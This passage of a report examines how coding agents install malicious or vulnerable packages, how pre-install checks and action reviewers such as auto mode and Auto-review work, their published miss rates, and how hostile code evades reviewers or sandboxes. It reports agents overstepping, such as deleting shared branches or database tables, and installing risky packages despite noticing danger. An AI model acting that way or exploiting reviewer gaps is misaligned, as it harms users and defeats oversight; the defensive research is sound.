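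After each run, a program listed the packages in the project's environment with their versions and sources, and fixed rules turned the list into a verdict, so the scoring didn't rely on what the agent said it had done. The rules also used the transcript, because an empty environment can mean either that the agent refused or that the build failed. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing. A warning afterwards counted as a miss, since a package can run code while it installs. No package existed under most of the misspelled names, so trying to install one was enough for a miss.

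Adding up the results for all nine configurations gives these totals:

| Class | What the attacker changed | Runs caught | Lowest and highest configuration |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Name | A package's name, to a misspelling or a plausible variant | 1,123 of 1,260 | 60%, 100% |
| Source | The place the package comes from | 127 of 360 | 2.5%, 100% |
| Version | The version, to one with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0%, 0% |
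| Configuration | A setting that redirects the installer | 30 of 90 | 0%, 100% |
| Program output | An error message, to recommend a package | 90 of 90 | 100%, 100% |

Agents corrected obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs. They did worse on package names that differ from the real one only in a hyphen or a dot. Cursor installed those in 28 of 30 runs, and within Claude Code the mid-sized model, Sonnet 4.6, caught fewer of them than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across the four scenarios that tested single names, agents installed the wrong package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the mistake, but only after running the installation.

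The results for sources are much worse. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the attack in all 40 of its runs, but the other eight configurations together caught it in only 87 of 320. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this comes from the training data. Security advisories are full of misspelled package names, whereas an extra package source is a routine setting that many companies use for their private code. If they are right, agents are good at spotting attacks that people have often written about and would miss new kinds.

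No configuration refused a vulnerable version. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, and the other seven configurations never mentioned it. A warning after installation is more useful for a vulnerable version than for a malicious package, because the vulnerable version does no harm until somebody exploits it. In a follow-up test, agents installed 20 vulnerable versions with each of three package managers. npm lists known vulnerabilities when it finishes, and Opus relayed that warning all 20 times, while GPT-5.5 relayed it once. With pip and Cargo, which print no such warning, neither model mentioned any of the vulnerabilities.

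Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people on the same projects, so their experiment can't show that agents are worse at this than developers. They cite research on 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose known-vulnerable versions more often than people did (2.46% against 1.64%).

### The same model in a different harness

Opus 4.8 missed only the vulnerable versions when it ran in Claude Code. To test whether a good enough model solves the problem, Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model on identical files in another harness, Copilot. When the package came from an untrusted source on the developer's own machine, Opus caught it in 10 of 10 runs through Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 through Copilot. Sonnet 4.6 did better through Copilot when the untrusted source was an external website, catching it in 10 of 10 runs there and 0 of 10 through Claude Code.

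When Opus refused, it had usually downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that collected secrets from the environment. Bagmar and Saraf think Claude Code's pause before each command gives the model a chance to make these checks, and that Copilot's built-in instructions make its models wary of unfamiliar domains. The swap is good evidence that the harness matters, but weaker evidence of why, because it changes everything about the harness at once. The runs were also non-interactive, so no person was using the pause.

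The harness's effect may be smaller for other attacks. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested 263 risky skills from public marketplaces with three harnesses and thirteen models. Two of the models ran in both Codex and Claude Code, and the share of cases in which each took an unsafe action differed by only two or three percentage points between the two harnesses. Still, a developer can't safely assume that a model's test results in one harness will hold in another.

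### Noticing when asked

In a further test by Bagmar and Saraf, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted source in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, Sonnet identified the package and recommended removing it every time. So the model could recognise the attack but didn't check for it while setting up the project. However, the user's question hinted at a problem by asking whether anything looked off, and Bagmar and Saraf report no matching test on harmless installations. Some of the ten catches might therefore reflect a readiness to find something wrong.

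Asking the agent to check beforehand also works, within limits. In tests with a hidden package source, three OpenAI models in Codex never caught the attack without a security prompt. They caught it 33% of the time with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with a rule that described this kind of attack. Each figure comes from 15 runs. The more specific prompts clearly helped, but the general reminder may not have, because the same models caught the same attack in 9 of 30 runs without it in the main experiment.

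None of those prompts had any effect on vulnerable versions, but an instruction to check every version against known vulnerabilities raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. A prompt therefore seems to trigger only the check it names, so whoever writes it has to think of the attack in advance.

Other studies find a similar gap. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini CLI and Qwen Code on skills containing a malicious command, and the agents explicitly recognised a danger in 1.99% of 5,629 runs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review insecure code the agents had written, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The agents tested included some running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the gap hasn't disappeared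 with newer models.

An agent can take an unsafe action because it doesn't notice the risk, or it can notice the risk and go ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues counted these failures separately. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent acted without noticing the risk in 18.6% of cases and despite noticing it in 8.0%. Failing to notice was the more common problem in every configuration they tested, so getting the agent to look for risks should help more than getting it to act on the ones it already notices.

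To get the agent to check for risks, they also gave it a file of safety instructions that it could load before using a skill. When the agent decided whether to load the file, the average rate of unsafe actions across four models fell only from 34% to 31%. An agent that hasn't noticed a risk has little reason to consult the file. When the file was always loaded, the rate fell to 18%, but agents wrongly obstructed 22.5% of 40 harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional. The file was also based on the benchmark's own list of attack types, so the results probably overstate how well it works.

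### Evidence of origin that agents don't open

Many projects publish provenance signals, evidence that lets others check where the software came from. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents use four of them:

- A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software.
- A signed release comes with a cryptographic signature, which anyone with the project's public key can check.
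- A build attestation is a signed statement from the build system about which source code and which builder produced the file.
- A channel declaration names the websites and accounts that speak for the project.

Shan drew six research projects at random from a larger collection, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, and made nine copies of each. One copy was unmodified. Four each had one of four signals, and another had all four. Two more had a signature or an attestation from the wrong identity, as a forged release might. In the last copy, the project's descriptions of itself conflicted. Shan deposited the hypotheses, the selection of projects and the analysis plan before the first trial, so the analysis could not be chosen afterwards to make the results look better.

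In each trial, an agent received one copy in a container and had to install it. One of the two harnesses asked for approval before every command, and the other didn't. Container logs recorded which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. A trial was positive if the agent opened a signal before it decided whether to install. Running a command that checks a signature or an attestation would have counted as verification, a stricter result.

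The three models in the main study completed 1,920 trials. Nine were positive, and the agent ran a verification command in none of them. Copies with signals produced 8 positives in 1,344 trials, and the unmodified copies produced none in 384, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ninth positive came from a copy with conflicting descriptions. Shan also ran a smaller supplementary study with three frontier models, using only the unmodified copy and the copy with all four signals.

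| Model | Trials | Positive trials | Cost per trial |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, on Shan's own computer | 1,200 | 0 | No charge |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.103 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | $0.048 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | $0.068 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | $1.001 |

Claude Fable 5 cost about ten times as much per trial as Claude Sonnet 5 but opened none of the evidence in its 50 trials. With that few trials, its true rate of opening evidence could still be as high as 7%. It refused to install in 6 of the 50, a much higher refusal rate than Sonnet's. Sonnet cost 4.11 dollars per positive trial. The supplement stopped at 194 of 216 planned trials because spending had reached the 100-dollar cap.

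Requiring the agent to ask for approval made no visible difference, with 3 positives in 960 trials, compared with 6 in 960 without the requirement. A script granted all 4,498 requests, so the trials show only that having to ask doesn't prompt the agent to check. They didn't test which requests a person would have refused.

The figure of 9 in 1,920 makes agents look slightly worse than they are. The Qwen model ran 1,200 of the trials and took about two turns in each, so it hardly explored the projects. Without it, the rate is still very low, at 9 in 720, or 1.25%. All nine positives came from one model on two projects. The containers had no network, and most installations failed for lack of dependencies. These limitations don't explain why no agent on any model ran a verification command.

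An agent might not have learned much from opening the signals anyway. In Shan's copies, the public key was in the same folder as the signature. An attacker who controls a repository can replace both, so a successful signature check would prove little unless the key came from somewhere else.

Package registries offer a better basis because they record how a project published its earlier releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, studied an optional rule in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. A release published with a stolen password may have such weaker evidence. The rule blocked 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because maintainers had published a fix for an older version by hand. Only 17.5% of attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with.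 Of 17 malicious releases that the rule flagged, 15 could have passed because the attackers had enough access to add the evidence.

### How a pre-install check decides

Both experiments led their authors to the same recommendation, which is to build the check into the harness instead of relying on the model. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code, a program of about 400 lines that runs whenever the agent is about to execute a shell command. It contains no language model, so the same command gets the same answer as long as the registry and the vulnerability database haven't changed. It works in this order:

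1. It reads the pending command. If the command isn't an installation with pip, Python's package installer, it goes ahead.
2. It extracts the package names, the versions, the package sources and any files that list further dependencies.
3. It looks for a setting that would redirect pip to a different configuration.
4. It compares every source with a short list of trusted addresses.
5. It opens the listed files and searches them for extra sources and fixed versions that don't appear in the command.
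6. It compares each name with a list of popular packages and flags one that differs by a single letter, by two swapped letters or only in its punctuation. It also flags a name that doesn't exist in the public registry, PyPI, or that first appeared there less than 30 days ago.
7. It looks up each fixed version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, and flags it if a repaired version is available.
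8. If it has flagged anything, it blocks the command and returns the reasons to the agent, which can correct the command or ask the user.

The check caught ten of the eleven scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf ran it against, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the error message that recommends a package, which every agent had caught, because the package is real and has an ordinary name. The two methods therefore complement each other, at least on these scenarios. However, Bagmar and Saraf built the check with the same scenarios in mind and say the result doesn't show how well it would generalize.

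The test for false alarms was narrow. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, each because its name differs by one letter from another real package's. A user could exempt those five once and get no more alarms about them. But popular packages are the easiest case, since none of them is new or obscure, and the test left out the version check. In practice, the source check would probably cause the most false alarms. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that more than 10,000 public dependency lists point to a separate address for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. That address isn't on the check's trusted list. A company with its own package server would get an alarm at every installation until it added the server to the list.

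### Attacks that pass the check

The check examines only the text of a command, so it misses installations whose packages aren't named in the command. Some newer Python tools install everything a project file lists with a single short command. A script can also start pip itself, and the published outline of the check would let the script through. This seems inconsistent with the reported detection in the configuration class, where a build file starts the installation. Bagmar and Saraf say that a production version should examine the full set of packages the installer is about to fetch, which would close most of these gaps and cover indirect dependencies.

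A fuller list wouldn't help against a trusted package that has turned malicious until a database lists the problem. The age check doesn't help either, because it uses the date the package first appeared, not the date of this version. These checks also don't cover the project's own code, so in the recruiter's coding test, the agent could install every dependency correctly and still run the attacker's code afterwards.

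*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a newer program that also checks the dependency list when the agent writes it. It works across six package systems and blocks any dependency that doesn't exist or isn't the latest release. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the agents ended up with the latest release in 93% and 96%, respectively, of the runs where they had first chosen an outdated one.

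DeepSeek sometimes mistook the check's message for a prompt injection, because the message recommended versions newer than any the model had learned about. Opus's output never mentioned this suspicion. Claude Code tells its model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, while OpenCode, the harness that ran DeepSeek, passed the message on as an unexplained error. A check that blocks a command therefore also depends on the harness to tell the model where the message came from.

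Requiring the latest release also conflicts with a waiting period. When an attacker has just taken over a publisher's account, the latest release is the malicious one, and YUL would direct the agent to it. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from attacks with stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them. A better rule would require the newest release that has passed a waiting period like Dependabot's.

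### What a clean review is worth

A developer can also ask the agent to review a project thoroughly before anything runs. The closest test of this is in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which compared six detectors of malicious skills. The best detector overall is a set of instructions that has a coding agent check where a skill comes from, read every file, and judge whether the permissions fit the skill's purpose. The agent couldn't run code or browse the web during the review. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

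If a review of the recruiter's coding test were equally accurate, a clean report would lower the chance that the test is hostile from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,300, because harmless projects get clean reports about 13 times as often as hostile ones (93.7% against 7.0%). That is still above the break-even point of 1 in 3,000, so isolation would still be worthwhile. The true chance is probably higher, since the comparison left out ambiguous skills, and a repository can be far larger than a skill and give an attacker more places to hide something.

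A bad report is worth acting on, even though most bad reports would be false alarms. At the same starting rate, about 13% of flagged projects would be hostile, which easily justifies a virtual machine. But some detectors flag so many projects that their warnings lose their value. One from NVIDIA recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills on a public marketplace. False alarms usually happen because a detector flags a sensitive operation, such as reading a credential, without checking whether the skill needs it to do its job.

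The agent must open the project to review it, and in some harnesses opening a project has been enough to run an attacker's code. The files may also contain instructions aimed at the agent. The review should therefore take place in an isolated environment with no credentials, where the agent can read files but not run them. This means the developer chooses the isolation level before the review, and the agent's findings are mainly useful for deciding whether to give the project more access later.

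## Having a separate model judge each action

An action reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks each action just before it runs. It can judge commands that the agent hadn't yet proposed at the project review, which happens once, before the work starts. The best documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, at first only on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a middle option between approving every command and turning the checks off, for developers who wanted to start a long task and leave it running unattended. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week. Recent versions of Claude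 Code also start interactive sessions in auto mode on every other plan, including for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider.

Anthropic designed the reviewer around four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, make an honest mistake, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to the first two because it had examples of these from its own staff's work. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. A hostile package doesn't fit any of the four well, because the agent can behave sensibly throughout and the harm comes from the code it runs.

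### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it asks a separate model to review an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's own permission rules settle most of the actions they match. Of the remaining actions, reading and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, except for edits to a few protected files. The separate model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder.

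When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command. But narrow rules stay in force. If a developer's personal settings allow `npm test`, the command runs without review, even in a stranger's project. Another setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which delays each one slightly.

Without such a rule, the reviewer does judge the commands in the npm example, but its default instructions lean towards allowing them. They make an exception for installing packages that the project declares, and they treat the project folder as trusted. This suits a developer working on their own code. In a recruiter's coding test, though, the attacker may have written the package list and everything else in the folder. Auto mode would then assume the folder is safe when the developer needs to find out whether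 it is.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. If a page contains an instruction to send the user's keys to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't receive the page, but the agent's attempt to send the keys is suspicious even without it.

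The reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, so if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. But when Anthropic added those messages and results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

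Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few more facts. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and sends the result to the reviewer.

Anthropic doesn't let a project's own settings files configure the reviewer, because a repository could then supply its own exceptions. But `CLAUDE.md` also comes with the repository, and its text reaches both the agent and the reviewer, which seems to be a gap in this design. A developer who opens a stranger's project in auto mode should read that file first.

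Two further checks cover what this review misses. A separate system scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results. The reviewer also examines any task that the agent hands to another agent, because the second agent's reviewer would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's own request.

### Two stages and two kinds of refusal

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. An action that passes runs at once. If the verdict is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. Only a small share of actions need this slower second stage.

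The rules also differ in whether the user's approval can override them. Approval can't override the rule against sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other rules, such as those on production deployments and force-pushing (which overwrites a shared history), can be overridden if the user names the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

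Users and companies can add to the fixed refusals, but if they write a new list without the marker for the defaults, they lose the built-in ones. A restriction stated in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still, because it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. An ordinary permission rule that denies the command is more dependable, because Claude Code applies it before consulting the reviewer.

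When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. In unattended runs there is usually nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

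Returning to manual approval leaves the most disputed actions to the user, although human testers did far worse than the reviewer model in Anthropic's experiment. This is still a reasonable choice because the reviewer's usual mistake is about what the user consented to, which the user knows, and a prompt that follows several blocks is rare enough to attract attention.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own action reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. The reviewer answers requests from Codex that would otherwise go to the user. Most of these are requests to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to use the network or edit files outside the project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and Codex keeps working in its sandbox under the same limits as before.

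*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without any review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

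| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What the reviewer judges | Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
| Sandbox for shell commands by default | Off | On |
| Results of the agent's tool calls | Removed | Included where relevant |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

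The two companies treat tool results differently. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant ones and can occasionally look things up itself, so it has a better chance of finding out where a job number came from. This also exposes it to hostile text. OpenAI withholds the agent's private reasoning but includes the updates that the agent writes for the user. Anthropic removes those updates because they might persuade the reviewer.

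The sandbox matters more for unfamiliar code. When Codex runs `npm test` within its default limits, no reviewer examines the command, but the tests have no network connection and can write only to approved folders. Claude Code's reviewer examines the command, but any tests it allows run with all of the developer's access unless the developer has turned on a sandbox. Codex is weaker against harm within the project, because a script can delete the source code without leaving the sandbox, so no reviewer examines it.

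A mistaken approval is serious in Codex too, since the approved command may run outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover their routine work. This is better than loosening the reviewer's policy, because it also leaves the reviewer fewer chances to approve something harmful.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on March 25, 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. It measured misses separately on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

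| | False alarms, real sessions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, attempts to send data out |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. The first stage alone missed 18 of the 1,000 attempts to send data out, and the second let through another 39. In both tests, more than half of the final misses are actions the first stage would have blocked. Developers with a lot to lose might reasonably prefer the first stage alone, if they could tolerate a false block about once every twelve actions.

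The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the reviewer would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, so only one block in six would be justified. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. It would matter more if a person had to investigate every block.

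OpenAI's figures look better but come from easier or different material. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three attack categories. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when further categories such as destructive deletion are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, because users may have been wrong to approve some of them.

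Only one published test compares the two products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. The test is good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but it is weaker evidence for the value of Anthropic's reviewer than for OpenAI's. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

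Miss rates were higher in two other evaluations than in Anthropic's test of attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode in a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), and Anthropic strengthened it during the pilot. Afterward, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped on deliberately ambiguous requests. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

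These rates vary too widely for any one of them to be auto mode's general miss rate. A team would need to test the reviewer on its own work to know how it performs there.

### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severity 7 on the ten-point scale means harm such as deleting rows from a production database.

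Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode reduced the risk by that much. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that in each mode, 10 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm, and the systems flag all 10. If they flag 160 of every 10,000 sessions in manual mode and 400 in auto mode, harmful sessions make up 6.3% and 2.5% of the flagged ones. Those shares almost exactly match what Anthropic found, even though the two modes are equally dangerous in this example. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but to rule out this possibility,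 Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions.

Users also chose the mode themselves, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic advised them to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If developers followed that advice, agents would have had access to more production databases in manual sessions, and so more opportunity to cause severe harm. Those who chose auto mode may also have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. A fairer comparison would randomly assign the mode to similar users doing similar work.

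The grading could favour auto mode as well. Both the reviewer and the grading model had to decide whether the user had asked for an action. If they tend to misread consent in the same way, the grader will count some of the reviewer's mistakes as correct.

### Code that the command doesn't show

The most informative independent test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers the same problem as the npm example. It includes 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool from the project, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version, with the same request and command, in which the tool does only what it is supposed to do. A reviewer that receives only the request and the command cannot distinguish the two versions.

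With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced the reviewer with their own system, Caper, and left the rest of Claude Code unchanged. Caper runs each command in a container without a network connection, records what the command does, and gives the reviewing model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the share of harmless counterparts that the reviewer blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

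In one task, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, and the database lost three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the model to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Giving a reviewer the code to read is of limited help. In another test, the model read the files that a command refers to and predicted what would happen. This reduced harm to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because it blocked commands when its predictions were uncertain. With observed effects instead of predictions, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the twins.

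The test doesn't measure auto mode as customers use it, because the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer on gpt-5.6-luna, neither of which is an Anthropic model. Each task also ran only once. Claude models might well do better, but even a stronger model couldn't determine what a script does if the script wasn't included in its input.

A malicious program could evade Caper by detecting the container or by waiting before it does any harm, and neither of the study's benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to the system. Caper can't undo anything that has left the container, so the trial run has no network access. The reviewer becomes much better at judging a command only after the command has run in isolation.

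### Objections to trusting the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the results they publish about their own reviewers. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, so it has good reason to want people to switch. But it also published the unflattering 17% figure and had outsiders test the product. Willison, who proposed the lethal trifecta, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. The independent studies so far used unusually hard cases, so they show where the reviewer fails but not how often it fails in ordinary work.

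Another complaint is that users can't inspect the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer that offers little transparency or control. Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action without asking even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Codex did better because the reviewer had a visible setting that was off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

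Claude Code's users can print the reviewer's rules, see which actions it blocked and mark one for another attempt. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and returns a reason with each denial. These features are most useful for correcting false alarms. Mistaken approvals are more harmful, but they don't appear in a list of blocked actions. Users also can't predict from the written rules how a model will apply them to a particular command.

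The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the actions of other Claude models, and OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. Agents often failed to question an unfamiliar package source during set-up, perhaps because such sources are common in their training data. A reviewer with similar training could easily see the same command as routine.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the reviewer has a different job from the agent, which is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. The earlier experiments give this some support, since Sonnet 4.6 identified a malicious package only when the user asked for a security review.

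Using a reviewer from another company might reduce its overlap with the agent, but it wouldn't give the reviewer information it lacks. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' test, the agent and the reviewer came from different developers, and the reviewer still let most of the hidden harm through. For unfamiliar code, the information the reviewer receives probably matters more than who trained it.

### Why permission to run is not an isolation level

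Like a permission prompt, an action reviewer controls whether an action may start, but not what the resulting processes can access. If it allows `npm test`, the test script can read the same files and keys as if the developer had approved the command.

A reviewer comes closest to setting the isolation level when it decides whether a command may run outside the sandbox. Auto-review mainly decides such requests, and auto mode can do something similar. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the agent lists the internet addresses a command needs, the reviewer judges them together with the command, and an approval opens those addresses for that command only. Somebody must already have turned on the sandbox, though. A model's verdict could also help choose the level for a whole task, but neither product uses its reviewer for that.

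The break-even calculation gives the miss rate a reviewer would need to replace isolation. In the recruiter's coding test, the assumed chance of an attack was 1 in 100, and isolation was worthwhile above 1 in 3,000. Skipping isolation would therefore make sense only if the reviewer missed fewer than 1 in 30 attacks, or about 3.3%. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts to send data out, the lowest of its published miss rates for dangerous actions. It probably misses malicious code hidden in a project much more often, since the harmful part may never appear in a command.

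In its March announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it and continued to recommend isolated environments. It warned that the reviewer may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it doesn't know enough about the surroundings. Isolation limits the damage in both cases without requiring anyone to interpret the request.

By September, the advice had softened. The table of common set-ups in Anthropic's documentation listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None" and described a sandbox or container as additional protection. That is poor advice for working in a stranger's repository, though it is defensible for a developer's own project, where the main danger is an overeager agent and the reviewer catches most of what goes wrong.

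OpenAI combines the two internally by turning on Auto-review, requiring Codex to stay in a sandbox, and allowing network access only to expected destinations unless an unfamiliar one is approved. Auto-review doesn't check a malicious test script that runs inside the sandbox, but the network rules still limit where the script can send data.

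## Fixing levels in advance by rule

A rule can set the isolation level for a whole class of tasks, so that nobody has to judge each one. OpenAI, for example, requires Codex to stay in a sandbox for internal work. Such a rule applies however busy people are, and it gives two colleagues the same isolation level for the same job. When developers choose for themselves, the level seems to vary more with the person than with the task. But somebody still has to define the classes, and a person or a system has to decide which class a new task belongs to.

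### A role for each step

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes tying isolation to the agent's role. It starts from a design called plan-then-execute, in which a planner model turns the user's request into a list of steps before it reads any outside material, and a separate executor carries them out. Hostile text in a file or web page can corrupt the data the executor handles, but it can't add a step to the plan.

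In their proposal, the planner also assigns roles, and a fixed table lists what each role may do. A CodeExecutor agent always runs in a Docker container. A ReportReader agent might run directly on the machine with read-only access, because putting every harmless step in a container would be slow and expensive at scale.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a project's failing tests. The planner writes two steps. In the first, the system creates a new container, copies the code into it, runs the tests, saves the output and destroys the container. In the second, an agent outside the container reads the saved output and summarizes it.

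If the planner mistakenly gives the first step to a ReportReader, the table doesn't let that role run code, so the step fails instead of running unprotected. The second step is riskier than it looks, because the output of a hostile test suite is untrusted text, and an agent that can read the whole machine can read its keys. Whether the agent could send those keys out depends on its other tools and on the steps that follow. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan in which an agent summarizes a report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. Malicious text in the report would reach the chief executive's inbox even though the agent followed the plan exactly.

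So a model that has seen only the request chooses the role. This protects the choice from a hostile README, but the wording of a request is weak evidence of its risk. Del Rosario and colleagues also describe a version in which the planner revises the plan after a step fails. That planner reads results, which an attacker may have written.

Roles are also based on what the agent does, regardless of whose code it runs. A CodeExecutor would run both a company's own test suite and a recruiter's coding test, so its container has to be strong enough to isolate the recruiter's code.

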